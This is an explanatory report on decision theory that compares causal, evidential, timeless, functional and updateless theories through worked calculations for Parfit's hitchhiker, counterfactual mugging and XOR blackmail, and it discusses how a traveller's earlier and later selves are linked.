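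This argument is weaker in the hitchhiker case. The driver makes mistakes, so forecasting that a traveller won't pay when she would is improbable but not contradictory. Yudkowsky extends the argument by saying that an agent should give no weight to situations in which a perfect prediction fails and little weight to those in which a good one fails. But a follower of CDT already believes that the forecast is probably right. She denies that this belief should affect her calculation of what a different act would cause, and an improbable mismatch gives her less reason to change her mind than an impossible one.

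Yudkowsky also objects to the predictions that CDT's surgery produces. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has filled the opaque box for 63 of the last 100 players. An agent who assumes a 63% chance that the box is full, whatever she does, will want to take both boxes and place a $100 bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full. The predictor has foreseen that she will take both, so the box is empty and she loses the bet. Under CDT, she can avoid this loss by predicting her own choice and adjusting the 63% before she bets. Yudkowsky counts the need for this adjustment against CDT, because TDT already assigns the right probability to each option.

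No experiment can settle the dispute, because an agent can correctly predict the results of the act she performs whichever theory she follows, but the theories disagree about the acts she doesn't perform. Each side's test matches its own surgery. *Timeless Decision Theory* proposes that the two-boxer take one box, just once, to see whether it is empty. The paper also gives the two-boxer's answer, that a fair test would need some outside force, unknown to the predictor, to press the one-box button for her. In that test, the box would be empty.

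### How accurate the driver must be

Under TDT, the traveller pays only if the driver is accurate enough. Let *q* be the probability that he forecasts correctly, whichever output her computation has. "Pay" is then worth 999,000 × *q* and "refuse" is worth 1,000,000 × (1 − *q*), so paying is better when

999,000*q* > 1,000,000 × (1 − *q*)

1,999,000*q* > 1,000,000

*q* > 1,000,000 / 1,999,000 ≈ 0.50025

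More generally, if rescue is worth V to her and the driver charges c, his accuracy must exceed V / (2V − c) for her to pay. In Yudkowsky's own version the price is 100, so if rescue is still worth 1,000,000, the threshold is about 0.500025. If the driver charged half of V, his accuracy would have to exceed two-thirds.

A real driver might be better at recognising one sort of traveller than the other. Her choice then depends on how much more likely he is to take her if she would pay. A soft-hearted driver might take 60% of those who would pay and 59% of those who would refuse. "Pay" is then worth 599,400 and "refuse" 590,000, so a difference of one percentage point is enough for her to pay. But if he took 59.95% of those who would refuse, "refuse" would be worth 599,500 and she should keep her money.

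Yudkowsky argues that CDT gives a poor answer even if other people's treatment of us depends on our dispositions to a degree of only 0.0001. Such a faint dependence won't always change what we should do. If the driver were right 50.01% of the time, "pay" would be worth about 499,600 and "refuse" 499,900, so a follower of TDT would refuse, just as a follower of CDT would. But according to Yudkowsky, the expected utilities under CDT would still be slightly wrong. The error could matter in a choice that allows fine adjustments, such as how to divide a sum of money.

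### Where the theory runs out

The calculation assumes that the driver responds only to what the traveller would do in town. Yudkowsky calls a problem "decision-determined" if its outcome depends only on the choices the agent makes at some point in it, however she arrives at them. A problem meets this condition if the predictor fills a box for everyone who will take one box, but not if the predictor rewards people for picking the alphabetically first option because it comes first. Nozick's original problem also fails the condition, strictly speaking, because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who will decide by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky argues for TDT on the grounds that no other theory does better on decision-determined problems that the agent fully understands.

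Yudkowsky acknowledges that Parfit's hitchhiker is not purely decision-determined. Some people blush more easily than others whatever they are going to do, and some sincerely believe that they will pay but turn out to be wrong. In such a world, the ideal traveller would be sure in the desert that she would pay, which would convince the driver, and would then refuse and keep her 1,000. Yudkowsky replies that a sensible driver who knew of such people would stop relying on what travellers believe about themselves. The version with 99% accuracy excludes such people by stipulating that the driver predicts everyone's conduct equally well.

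A reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* raised a harder case, in which the other parties respond to the way an agent decides. Someone submits a computer program to play one round of a game against another program. Two programs that cooperate get 5 each and two that defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and its opponent 0. The other programs all follow TDT and have access to the submitted program's code. Each has a 50% chance of facing the submitted program and a 50% chance of facing another TDT program. If the submitted program follows CDT, it will defect, but the others will still cooperate, because cooperating gives them 2.5 on average and defecting only 1. The CDT program therefore gets 6, where a TDT program would have got 5. Yudkowsky answered that the original theory covers only cases in which the other party's behaviour is a direct transformation of the agent's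 own. This is true of the hitchhiker's driver but not of the programs in this game.

A deeper gap is that, according to the outline, there is no complete method for drawing the graph when computations depend on each other, when they are correlated to an uncertain degree, or when one computation reasons about another without running it. The driver is an example of the last case, because he doesn't reproduce the traveller's thinking neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky compares efficient prediction to the story of the young Gauss, who saw that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one. If a shortcut provably gives the same answer as the full computation, both can share a logical node, but a glance at someone's face provides no such proof.

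For fallible predictions, Yudkowsky therefore draws an arrow from the agent's node to the prediction, with a probability attached. He points the arrow this way because the driver's forecast would probably be different if the traveller's computation were different, while a different forecast would not alter her computation. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects that causal graphs are the wrong tool, because someone who knows A in a chain of causes from A to D can still learn more about D by observing a later link, whereas in a chain of proofs A already settles D. He also postpones the formal statement of the decision algorithm and describes the procedure in words. In his defence, the outline notes that CDT does no better at explaining where its own counterfactuals come from, and that the description of a philosophical puzzle usually includes the structure. In the hitchhiker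 story, for example, we are told that the driver forecasts what the traveller will do.

### From TDT to FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the idea in 2017 as functional decision theory (FDT). They dropped the talk of timelessness and called the relation that the logical node had represented "subjunctive dependence". If two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, so choosing a green calculator in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

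An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if her decision function had a different output, changing only what subjunctively depends on it. The driver's prediction can depend on her function if he has an accurate mental model of it, even if he doesn't use the same function himself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this model as a twin of the agent inside the predictor's mind. They take no position on whether functions exist as abstract objects.

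A LessWrong wiki entry, also titled *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes FDT as TDT's replacement. By its account, Wei Dai responded to Yudkowsky's early writing with updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent chooses by the beliefs she held before observing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped that FDT would cover both TDT and UDT, and they invited Dai to be a co-author. Dai declined because the paper treated logical dependence as a kind of causation, while UDT was meant to be closer in spirit to EDT. The entry says that FDT leaves open whether an agent should update on what she sees, although Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which she chooses among policies.

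FDT inherited TDT's difficulty about the graph. If the traveller's function outputs "refuse" when she is in town, it does so necessarily, just as 6,288 + 1,048 equals 7,336. Asking what would happen if it output "pay" then means reasoning from an impossibility. Ordinary logic doesn't help, because anything follows from a contradiction. A traveller who had proved that she would refuse could also prove that paying would make her rich and that it would kill her. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the "main drawback" of FDT relative to CDT.

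The traveller could try to avoid the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function, one that does output "pay". But the driver is forecasting the function she actually has. To keep his forecast in line with her choice, she would have to imagine him forecasting as though her own function behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

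Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem technical rather than philosophical. They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and that people can often tell when someone is predicting them and what follows from it. An agent also doesn't need a general theory of impossible suppositions, because she only has to know how particular predictions would differ if her output did. They point to philosophers' research on conditionals with impossible antecedents, and to work on assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. The traveller could use the second kind of research to work out how confident to be that her computation outputs "pay", but she would still need to know which other facts to change when she supposes that it does. The wiki entry, last revised in 2025, describes the successor theories mainly by how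 they treat observations, and refers readers to Yudkowsky's original paper for the details of the graph.

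## Whether timeless decision theory still pays after seeing the town

In the desert, the traveller's calculation under TDT favours paying, but at the cash machine she knows what the driver decided. She would set this knowledge aside under UDT, but TDT has her update on it, as EDT does, and under EDT that update is enough to make her keep her money. A separate argument is therefore needed to show that she still pays in town under TDT.

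### The disagreement

According to Arbital, a traveller who follows TDT pays "even without the updateless feature". In town, she reasons that if her algorithm had output "refuse", she would have died in the desert, so she gives refusing a very low expected utility. An updateless traveller pays for a different reason. She works out that the best policy is to pay on seeing the city, and arriving there doesn't change the calculation. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky also lists the hitchhiker among the problems TDT solves. He mentions UDT as a separate proposal that may have solved one of the problems TDT left open.

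Critics reply that TDT must refuse. Once the traveller has updated on being in town, she is certain that the driver took her. Whether her computation outputs "pay" or "refuse" cannot then affect the ride, so paying only loses her 1,000.

The critics also raise counterfactual mugging, a case in which an agent learns that she has lost a coin toss and must decide whether to pay. They argue that an agent who updates first and then considers what follows from her output refuses to pay both here and in the hitchhiker case, while an agent who doesn't update pays in both. Yudkowsky said that TDT pays in the hitchhiker case, but that he had no general theory that pays in counterfactual mugging. The critics argue that no single way of treating observations could produce that combination.

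If the driver is infallible, a traveller who would refuse to pay never reaches town, so there is no refusal there to evaluate. That would distinguish her from someone who has lost a coin toss, who can still refuse to pay. But if the driver has even one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making a mistake, a refuser could reach town. Her arrival would be very unlikely, but that no longer affects the decision of a traveller who has already updated on being in town. A defence of TDT has to explain how the theory handles this observation when the driver can be wrong.

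### Three ways to use the observation

TDT's formula weights each outcome by the probability that it would occur if the computation had a particular output, given the rest of what the agent knows. When she knows that she is in town, "given" can be read in at least three ways. The arithmetic for all three is this report's own and uses the 99% driver and the payoffs from earlier.

**Reading A: ignore the town.** The traveller sets her output to "pay" or "refuse" in the graph she had in the desert and recomputes everything that depends on it:

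- Pay: 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010
- Refuse: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

She pays. However, she has left her observation out of the calculation, which is what an updateless agent does.

**Reading B: hold the town fixed.** The traveller sets her output and then considers only the outcomes in which she is in town:

- Pay: 1 × 999,000 = 999,000
- Refuse: 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000

She refuses to pay, as the critics say she must. The graph still has an arrow from her output to the driver's forecast, but it doesn't affect the result because she counts only cases in which he forecast payment. The figures are the same as under EDT and CDT.

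In **Reading C**, the traveller uses the town as evidence only about facts that don't depend on her output. She then sets the output and recomputes whether she would have had the ride.

Suppose someone finds the pavement slippery and uses Pearl's method to work out whether it would have been slippery with the sprinkler off. She first uses the slipperiness as evidence to update her opinion about whether it rained, which doesn't depend on the sprinkler. She then switches the sprinkler off in the graph, keeps her new opinion about the rain, and recomputes the state of the pavement. If she held the slipperiness fixed instead, she would have to conclude that the pavement would have been slippery whatever the sprinkler did.

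Readings B and C use the same observation and the same surgery in different orders. Under B, the traveller performs the surgery and then conditions on being in town. Under C, she conditions first, and the surgery can then change whether she is in town.

In the hitchhiker case, the fact that plays the part of the rain is whether the driver has made a mistake about this traveller. Suppose for now that a mistaken driver forecasts the opposite of what she would do, whichever that is, and that this happens 1% of the time. She can have reached town in two ways. Either she would pay and he made no mistake, or she would refuse and he did. Let *c* be her credence, before she sees the town, that she would pay there. Then

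P(mistake | in town) = 0.01 × (1 − *c*) / [0.99 × *c* + 0.01 × (1 − *c*)]

If *c* is 0.5, this comes to 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01. The chance of a mistake is 1%, just as it was before. If her output is "pay", she gets the ride provided that he made no mistake, and if it is "refuse", she gets it only if he did:

- Pay: 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010
- Refuse: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

The result is the same as under reading A, but here the traveller has updated. She is certain that she is in town and 99% confident that she will pay, because 99 in 100 of the people there are payers. Her observation happens not to change the probability of a mistake.

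A critic can object that she gives 99% weight to dying in the desert if she refuses, even though she can see the cash machine in front of her. She doesn't believe that she is in the desert or that refusing would send her back. Her claim is about what would have happened if her computation had produced a different output, just as someone standing on a bridge can judge that it would have collapsed without its bolts. The objection still has force against using such a judgment to choose an act, since the person on the bridge isn't deciding anything. Reading C shows that a theory can update and still recommend payment, which the critics' dilemma was meant to rule out, but it doesn't show that the recommendation is a good one.

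### What she expects of herself

A credence of 0.5 is a convenient assumption, and the result under reading C depends on it. The table gives the same calculation for other values of *c*.

| Credence, before seeing the town, that she would pay | Chance of a mistake, given the town | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01% | 998,898 | 102 |
| 50% | 1% | 989,010 | 10,000 |
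| 10% | 8.3% | 915,750 | 83,333 |
| 1% | 50% | 499,500 | 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 90,074 | 909,836 |

The two options are equally good when *c* is about 1.001%, and below that she refuses. If only 100 of 10,000 travellers would pay, the driver takes 99 of them and mistakenly takes 99 of the 9,900 who would refuse, so half of the people at the cash machine are there by mistake. If a traveller thinks she is less than 1% likely to be a payer, her most likely explanation for being in town is that the driver misread her.

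She then holds that mistake fixed while she considers paying. If the driver gets her wrong whatever she is like, then had she been a payer, he would have taken her for a refuser and left her behind. Paying therefore seems to lose her the ride as well as the 1,000. She pays only if her credence that she will pay is above a threshold, which is always close to the driver's error rate. If he were wrong 10% of the time, she would need a credence of slightly more than 10%.

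A traveller whose credence starts above the tipping point finds that paying is better, which makes her more confident that she will pay. One who starts below it finds that refusing is better and becomes more confident that she will refuse. The two can have the same goals, follow the same theory and meet the same driver, who will rescue the first with a probability of 99% and the second with a probability of 1%. Under reading C, a follower of TDT who starts out nearly certain that she will refuse will probably stay in the desert, like Parfit's original traveller, even though she would have been right if she had started out expecting to pay.

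Yudkowsky's defence of the surgery assumes that an agent doesn't know her output until she has decided, which seems to exclude a traveller who is already sure that she will refuse. But being unsure is not enough to make a traveller pay, since one with a credence of 0.5% still refuses. The theory would have to supply a starting credence. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, gives a more formal account of TDT, but leaves the prior probabilities on logical nodes to "some other reasoning process" and lists how to assign them as an open problem. A probability of one half is an obvious starting point for whether a digit of a long multiplication is odd, but it is less obvious for the output of the traveller's own deliberation, about which she may have a great deal of evidence.

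Yudkowsky and Soares criticise EDT for a similar dependence on self-prediction. In their cosmic ray problem, an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she is almost certain that she will take the $1, then under EDT taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1. A TDT agent takes the $100, even under reading C. She has observed nothing that depends on her output, so the probability of a ray stays tiny whichever output she considers. Self-prediction becomes a problem for her only when she has seen something that her output helped to bring about, as the hitchhiker has.

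Being highly confident that she will pay gives the hitchhiker no reason to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an agent in the original Newcomb's problem who is almost sure that she will take only the opaque box, and therefore that it is full. They argue that she still shouldn't take both boxes, because when she imagines doing so, she also imagines her decision algorithm giving a different output and the box probably being empty. The first row of the table shows the corresponding result for the hitchhiker. The more confident she was that she would pay, the more certain she is that the driver read her correctly, and the worse refusing looks.

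The tipping point also depends on how the driver's mistakes come about. Suppose that misreading a payer and misreading a refuser are independent events, each with a probability of 1%. Perhaps a nervous smile would make him doubt an honest "yes", while a steady voice would make him believe a dishonest one. With a *c* of 0.5, paying is now worth about 998,900 and refusing about 19,900. The traveller switches to refusal only if *c* is below about 0.011%, because a driver who wrongly trusted her as a refuser would probably have trusted her as a payer too. The driver is 99% accurate in both versions, so his accuracy alone doesn't determine what she should do under reading C.

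### Counterfactual mugging

The critics' dilemma rests on a case that Vladimir Nesov devised and Yudkowsky discussed in his 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory*. Omega, a predictor who always describes its own procedures honestly, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. Before the toss, it had decided to ask her for 1,000 dollars if the coin landed heads. If the coin landed tails, it would give her 1,000,000 dollars, but only if it predicted that she would have paid the 1,000 after heads. The coin landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

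Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

and being someone who refuses is worth 0. After the toss, the agent knows that the million is out of reach and that paying will gain her nothing. Yudkowsky thought that she should pay all the same, because an agent who expected to meet many such offers would rewrite herself to accept them. But he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted the agent to decide as if she didn't know how the coin had landed, and said that he lacked a good formal way to express this. UDT provides one.

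Under reading A, the agent ignores the coin and pays, because paying is then worth 499,500. Under reading B, she holds heads fixed, so paying is worth −1,000 and refusing 0, and she refuses. These readings are the two halves of the critics' dilemma, in which an agent either ignores what she has seen and pays both the driver and Omega, or holds it fixed and pays neither.

Under reading C, she first infers from Omega's announcement that the coin landed heads. She then sets her output to "pay" and recomputes whatever depends on it. Omega's prediction changes, but the coin stays heads because nothing about her influenced how it fell. With the coin on heads, the prediction earns her nothing, so she refuses. The hitchhiker's ride does depend on her output, so she recomputes it too, and she pays unless she was almost sure that she would refuse. Reading C therefore has her refuse Omega and pay the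 driver, a combination that the critics thought impossible.

The critics could answer that a fallible driver's mistake is also a chance event, with a probability of 1%, and that it doesn't depend on the traveller's output any more than Omega's coin depends on the agent's. This is correct, and under reading C she does keep whatever she has learned about the mistake. The cases differ in how much the observation reveals. The agent learns from Omega how the coin landed, but the traveller learns from seeing the town only that either she pays and the driver made no mistake, or she refuses and he made one. If she could find out for certain that he had misread her, refusing would be worth 1,000,000 and paying 0, and she would refuse. She would also have found out what she was going to do, because the people in town who pay are exactly those he read correctly.

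How Omega makes its prediction could matter as well. One reader of Yudkowsky's post proposed a version in which, after tails, Omega simulates the agent being told that the coin landed heads and acts on the simulated answer. An agent who hears "heads" may then be the simulation, in which case the real coin landed tails and her answer decides whether her original gets the million. If she cares about the original's winnings, and the loss of simulated money costs her nothing, she should pay whenever

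P(simulation) × 1,000,000 > P(not simulation) × 1,000

which is true if the probability that she is the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001. She can update fully on what she hears and still pay, because the announcement no longer establishes how the real coin landed. The traveller who might be hallucinating the cash machine pays under EDT for much the same reason.

### A test from blackmail

Reading B has an awkward consequence in a case called XOR blackmail, though it may look cautious because it never asks an agent to suppose that what she can see isn't so. Yudkowsky and Soares take the case from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. An agent hears a rumour that termites have done 1,000,000 dollars' worth of damage to her house. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He will send her a letter asking for 1,000 dollars if and only if either there are no termites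 and she will pay on receiving it, or there are termites and she won't pay. She has now received the letter, which explains this rule.

The case has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. The letter arrives if she would pay and there are no termites, or if she would refuse and there are termites. Similarly, the traveller reaches town if she would pay and there was no mistake, or if she would refuse and there was a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should refuse after getting the letter, because paying can't get rid of termites. She pays under EDT because, given the letter, paying proves that the house has no termites.

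Under reading B, she pays too. If she sets her output to "pay" and then counts only the cases in which the letter arrives, there are no termites and she loses 1,000. If she sets it to "refuse", there are termites and she loses 1,000,000. TDT's surgery was supposed to prevent an agent from treating her choice as evidence in this way, but conditioning on the letter afterwards makes it evidence again. Under reading C, she fixes her probability of termites first and uses it for both outputs. Paying then costs her 1,000 if the house is sound and gains her nothing if it isn't, so she refuses, whatever she expected to do.

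| | Hitchhiker in town | Counterfactual mugging after heads | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ignore the observation | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| B: hold it fixed | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| C: infer, then recompute | Pays, unless nearly sure beforehand that she would refuse | Refuses | Refuses |

A defender of reading B could avoid paying the blackmailer by using a second surgery to fix the letter and cut it off from the termites. She would then refuse to pay in all three cases. But the traveller's arrival in town would likewise have no bearing on why the driver took her, and it is hard to see how an agent who treats her observations this way has updated on them.

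### What the texts support

Yudkowsky's two posts from 2009 count against reading A. Under that reading, a TDT agent ignores what she has observed, so she would pay Omega, and Yudkowsky would have had no reason to list counterfactual mugging as unsolved. The posts also count against reading B, under which the hitchhiker refuses to pay. Only reading C gives both results he reported. This is evidence of what he had in mind, but he may have reached the verdicts before he had a rule that produced them.

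The wording of the formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* is less decisive. Yudkowsky explains its notation as the counterfactual that setting one node leads to some result "given Z", where Z is the rest of the universe. If this is Pearl's method for counterfactuals, it means conditioning on Z first and then setting the node, as in reading C. But he doesn't say what to do when Z includes something that the output influences, and whether the hitchhiker pays depends on this.

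In town, the known initial state of the computation includes the sight of the town, so Yudkowsky's instruction to condition on that state could seem to favour reading B. Taken literally, the instruction would make the graph circular, which he says it must not be. The output influences the forecast, the forecast influences the ride, the ride determines what the traveller sees, and what she sees would influence the output. The simplest way to break the circle is to let the logical node stand for what the computation would output if it received the sight of the town, which is a fact about the computation whether or not she ever gets there. The town can then lie downstream of the node, and she can recompute the node.

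Arbital's argument fits reading C better than the others. The traveller doesn't use the updateless feature, which excludes A, and she imagines that she would have died in the desert, which excludes B. But the entry gives no calculation. It doesn't use her prior credence that she will pay or discuss what she should infer about the driver's mistakes.

For FDT, the texts support reading A. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an agent responds to an observation by changing which node she intervenes on, rather than by conditioning. They work through the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with one node for what she does on seeing a full box and another for what she does on seeing an empty one. Their expression lists the full box as a given, which looks like reading B, but their arithmetic includes the case where the box is empty. If she would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty, taking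 one box on seeing it full comes to 990,010, and taking both comes to 11,000. Had they held the full box fixed, the figures would have been 1,000,000 and 1,001,000, and she would have taken both.

So FDT's success in such cases doesn't show that TDT succeeds too. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw graphs with a separate node for the rule by which an agent decides. They define FDT as choosing the rule with the best expected result, without conditioning on what the agent has observed. They conclude that this omission, and not FDT's logical notion of causation, explains why the agent takes one box when both are transparent. A version of CDT that chose among rules and ignored observations would do the same. If we condition on the observation in their expression, it blocks the path from the rule through the prediction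 to the payoff, and the agent takes both boxes. The critics are therefore right about an agent who conditions after the surgery. MacDermott and colleagues contrast this with leaving the observation out. Reading C instead conditions before the surgery.

Altair uses the same surgery on a logical node. The worked example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players choose without seeing each other's choice, so there is no later observation to handle. The traveller pays if she applies this procedure to her graph from the desert. But if the graph already includes the town as a known fact, the procedure doesn't specify whether she should hold that fact fixed or recompute it.

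People who discussed the theory at the time noticed the gap. In a 2010 thread, *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, someone asked for a yes or no, and one person answered that TDT is "underspecified". Another thought it would be strange for a theory called timeless to refuse, since the agent's past self would have wanted her to pay. In *Counterfactual mugging*, a discussion of a variant of the case, a participant argued that a suitable graph could make a TDT agent agree to anything UDT recommends, but that she would not arrive at that graph naturally. In the hitchhiker case, the ordinary graph is enough for her to pay, provided that she conditions before she operates on it and did not arrive in town already convinced that she would refuse.

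## Whether the earlier and later selves are entangled

A traveller who follows TDT reasons at the cash machine as though her choice settles whether the driver took her, although he decided that before they set off. One defence is that her desert self and her town self are entangled. But "entangled" can refer to four different links. A causal link carries memories and intentions from one self to the other. With an evidential link, what one self does is a sign of what the other does, or of what somebody forecast. With a logical link, both selves depend on the answer to the same question. The fourth link is that both selves want the same things. Seeing the town affects each link differently.

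| Link | In the hitchhiker case | Theories that use it | Once she sees the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The desert self's memories and resolve reach the town self | CDT, EDT and TDT | Remains, but runs only forwards |
| Evidential | Paying is a sign that the driver forecast payment | EDT | Disappears for the forecast, but may remain for later choices |
| Logical | The forecast and the payment both depend on what she does in town | TDT | Remains only if she may recompute the rescue |
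| Shared interests | Both selves want her to be alive and to have money | CDT, EDT and TDT, through her utilities | Remains, but the rescue is already secure |

### What the desert self can pass on

Nobody disputes that the earlier self causally influences the later one. In town, the later self remembers the driver's question, her answer, and any resolution she made to pay. Psychologists, philosophers and decision theorists all study how people keep such resolutions, but Bermúdez notes in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality* that their literatures on self-control have stayed rather isolated from one another.

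A resolution could get the traveller out of the desert by binding her, but the hitchhiker case rules out binding. Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan and no longer decides anything. A resolution that doesn't bind her is only something she remembers in town, and remembering it doesn't make paying any cheaper. According to *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* (Gold 2013), decision theory treats weakness of will as a conflict between short-lived agents, where the present agent can influence later ones only by changing their incentives or their options. The traveller in the desert can't change either of these for her later self in town.

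The desert self can only forecast what the town self will do. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) raises the worry that someone who treats her own future choices as fixed features of her situation is disowning them. A person can reasonably plan around a compulsion, but nothing compels the town self to keep her money. She calculates and then decides, so the desert self seems to be treating her own reasoning as an external event to predict. Parfit's traveller can answer that she isn't shirking responsibility. She would decide now if she could, but she knows that she will reverse any decision made in the desert once she does the calculation in town.

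### Two selves with two questions

The earlier and later selves are the same person and follow the same theory, but they receive different inputs, so they need not run the same computation or decide alike.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai's original proposal for UDT, describes a decision-maker as a program S that takes an input X, containing all her memories and everything she senses, and chooses an output Y. The traveller's program stays the same, but her input changes from thirst and a driver's question in the desert to a cash machine and the memory of a ride in town. Like the algorithm "multiply by 987", her program can return different outputs for different inputs, so she may act differently in the two places. A traveller who follows EDT does this when she signs the payment order before she knows the driver's decision and then refuses to pay at the cash machine.

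The two selves also answer different questions, and neither one's output is a copy of the other's. The driver asks the desert self whether she will pay, and her output is a word and a facial expression. The town self must decide whether to pay, and her output is a payment or a refusal.

The selves share the value of S when its input is the town, which is what she does in town. The desert self tries to work out this value, and the driver works it out for himself from her answers and her face, which shows him her result. The town self carries it out. TDT's logical node represents this value, not her character or her decisions elsewhere.

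The link therefore depends on the desert self correctly predicting what S returns in town. If she persuades herself that she will pay when she won't, her belief doesn't change that output, just as a pupil who gets a sum wrong doesn't change its answer. To use the logical link, one has to suppose a different output in town and ask what the desert self and the driver would have forecast. Supposing a different forecast and asking what the town self would do tests only the causal link.

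Around 2011, a participant in a LessWrong discussion illustrated this by matching each theory to an imaginary being for whom its advice would obviously be right. The discussion was under DanielLC's post *The Difference Between Classical, Evidential, and Timeless Decision Theories*, in which "classical" means causal. CDT suits Sam Beckett, a television character who leaps without warning into other people's bodies, because nobody predicting what the hitchhiker would do could have foreseen him. EDT suits a spectator who shares the hitchhiker's utilities and can only hope that she does one thing or the other. TDT suits a god who controls mathematical truth and fixes the answer to the question "if you were Parfit's hitchhiker and prayed to me, would you pay?" That answer is the same at all times, and it determines both whether the driver picks her up and whether she pays.

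Another participant pointed out that the image works only if the god isn't allowed to infer, from the traveller's praying at a cash machine, that the driver must have taken her. The image shows what the two selves have in common, but it assumes that the traveller may still treat the rescue as undecided after she has seen the town. TDT needs a separate argument for that assumption, such as the one for updating first and doing the surgery afterwards.

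DanielLC's post compares the theories by what each takes as given. A follower of CDT wins given what has happened so far, a follower of EDT wins given what she knows, and a follower of TDT wins "a priori". For example, the payers among the 200 travellers from earlier do far better on average, even though refusing does at least as well both among those the driver took and among those left behind.

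A commenter compared this to Simpson's paradox, in which one treatment does better than another in every subgroup of patients but worse overall. DanielLC rejected the comparison, arguing that followers of CDT aren't making a mistake with averages but regard the two groups as facing different problems that happen to have the same solution. The comparison is still useful, because statisticians who meet Simpson's paradox ask whether the treatment influences which subgroup a patient ends up in. If it does, comparing patients within subgroups hides part of its effect. The corresponding question here is whether the traveller's choice in town influences which group she is in. It has no causal influence, and once she has seen the town, her choice is no longer evidence about her group either. Under TDT, she counts the output of her computation as an influence on her group, so she uses the overall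 averages.

### Paying as a sign of later payments

Once the traveller sees the town, her choice is no longer evidence about the forecast already made, but it is still evidence about forecasts that other drivers may make later. If she might be stranded again, she may therefore have a reason to pay now, even under EDT.

Suppose that she has a 2% chance of being stranded again, and that paying now raises her chance of rescue on that occasion by 0.1. The good news is then worth

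0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 2,000

and paying costs only 1,000, so she should pay. The required evidence is fairly weak. With a driver who is 99% accurate, her chance of a later rescue rises by about 0.1 if paying now makes her, say, 60% rather than 50% confident that she would pay next time. If her present choice showed for certain what she would do next time, it would be enough for her to have about 1 chance in 980 of being stranded again. The standard verdict on EDT therefore assumes that the traveller will never need this kind of rescue again, or that her choice tells her nothing about how she would behave if she did.

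CDT can also recommend paying if doing so would strengthen a habit or if the next driver might hear about it. But if paying only reveals a disposition the hitchhiker already has, it causes nothing useful, and under CDT she refuses. Under TDT, she may have a further reason to pay if her choice now and her choice next time count as outputs of the same computation. Strictly speaking, the two choices have different inputs, because next time she will remember this rescue.

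The evidentialist's argument fails if there is a known last occasion. Suppose the traveller knows she will be stranded exactly once more. Under EDT, she will refuse to pay after that rescue because there will be no later rescue for her payment to be evidence about. She can work this out today, so paying today isn't evidence that she will pay then, and she refuses now as well. If there is instead a 2% chance of being stranded again after every rescue, no occasion is known to be the last, so she can't reason backward from a final refusal.

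A deeper objection, close to the tickle defence, is that an agent who is sure of her own theory learns nothing from her acts. If the traveller knows that she follows EDT and has worked out what it recommends, she can already predict what she will do next time. In the discussion under DanielLC's post, a participant working through the medical case about smoking met this difficulty and wondered whether an ideal follower of EDT might be a contradiction. Similarly, Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that an EDT agent facing Newcomb's problem will eventually learn to take both boxes if the predictor knows no more about her choice than she does.

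How much this matters for the hitchhiker depends on what she would conclude from an unexpected refusal. Suppose she is almost certain that she will pay on every occasion. If she would put a refusal down to a slip, refusing now is no evidence about what she will do next time. She should then refuse, because it saves her 1,000 without lowering her chance of a later rescue. Her confidence that she will pay thus gives her a reason not to, which undermines that confidence. Now suppose she thinks that nine in ten such refusals would be slips and the tenth would show that she is really someone who refuses. Her chance of a later rescue is then 99% if she pays now and 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 1% = 89.2% if she refuses. The difference is again about 0.1, so paying is worth about 1,960, more than the 1,000 it costs. She should keep paying as long as more than about 1 in 20 unexpected refusals would show that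 she is someone who refuses. The objection is therefore decisive against an agent with perfect self-knowledge but much weaker against one who can still learn about herself.

People are in the second position, and one theory of willpower relies on this. Ainslie, in *"Eyes open" self-control* (2012), explains how people resist temptation without binding themselves. They predict their own later choices, and each choice they make changes the prediction. Someone on a diet may refuse a slice of cake because eating it would lead her to expect to eat tomorrow's slice too.

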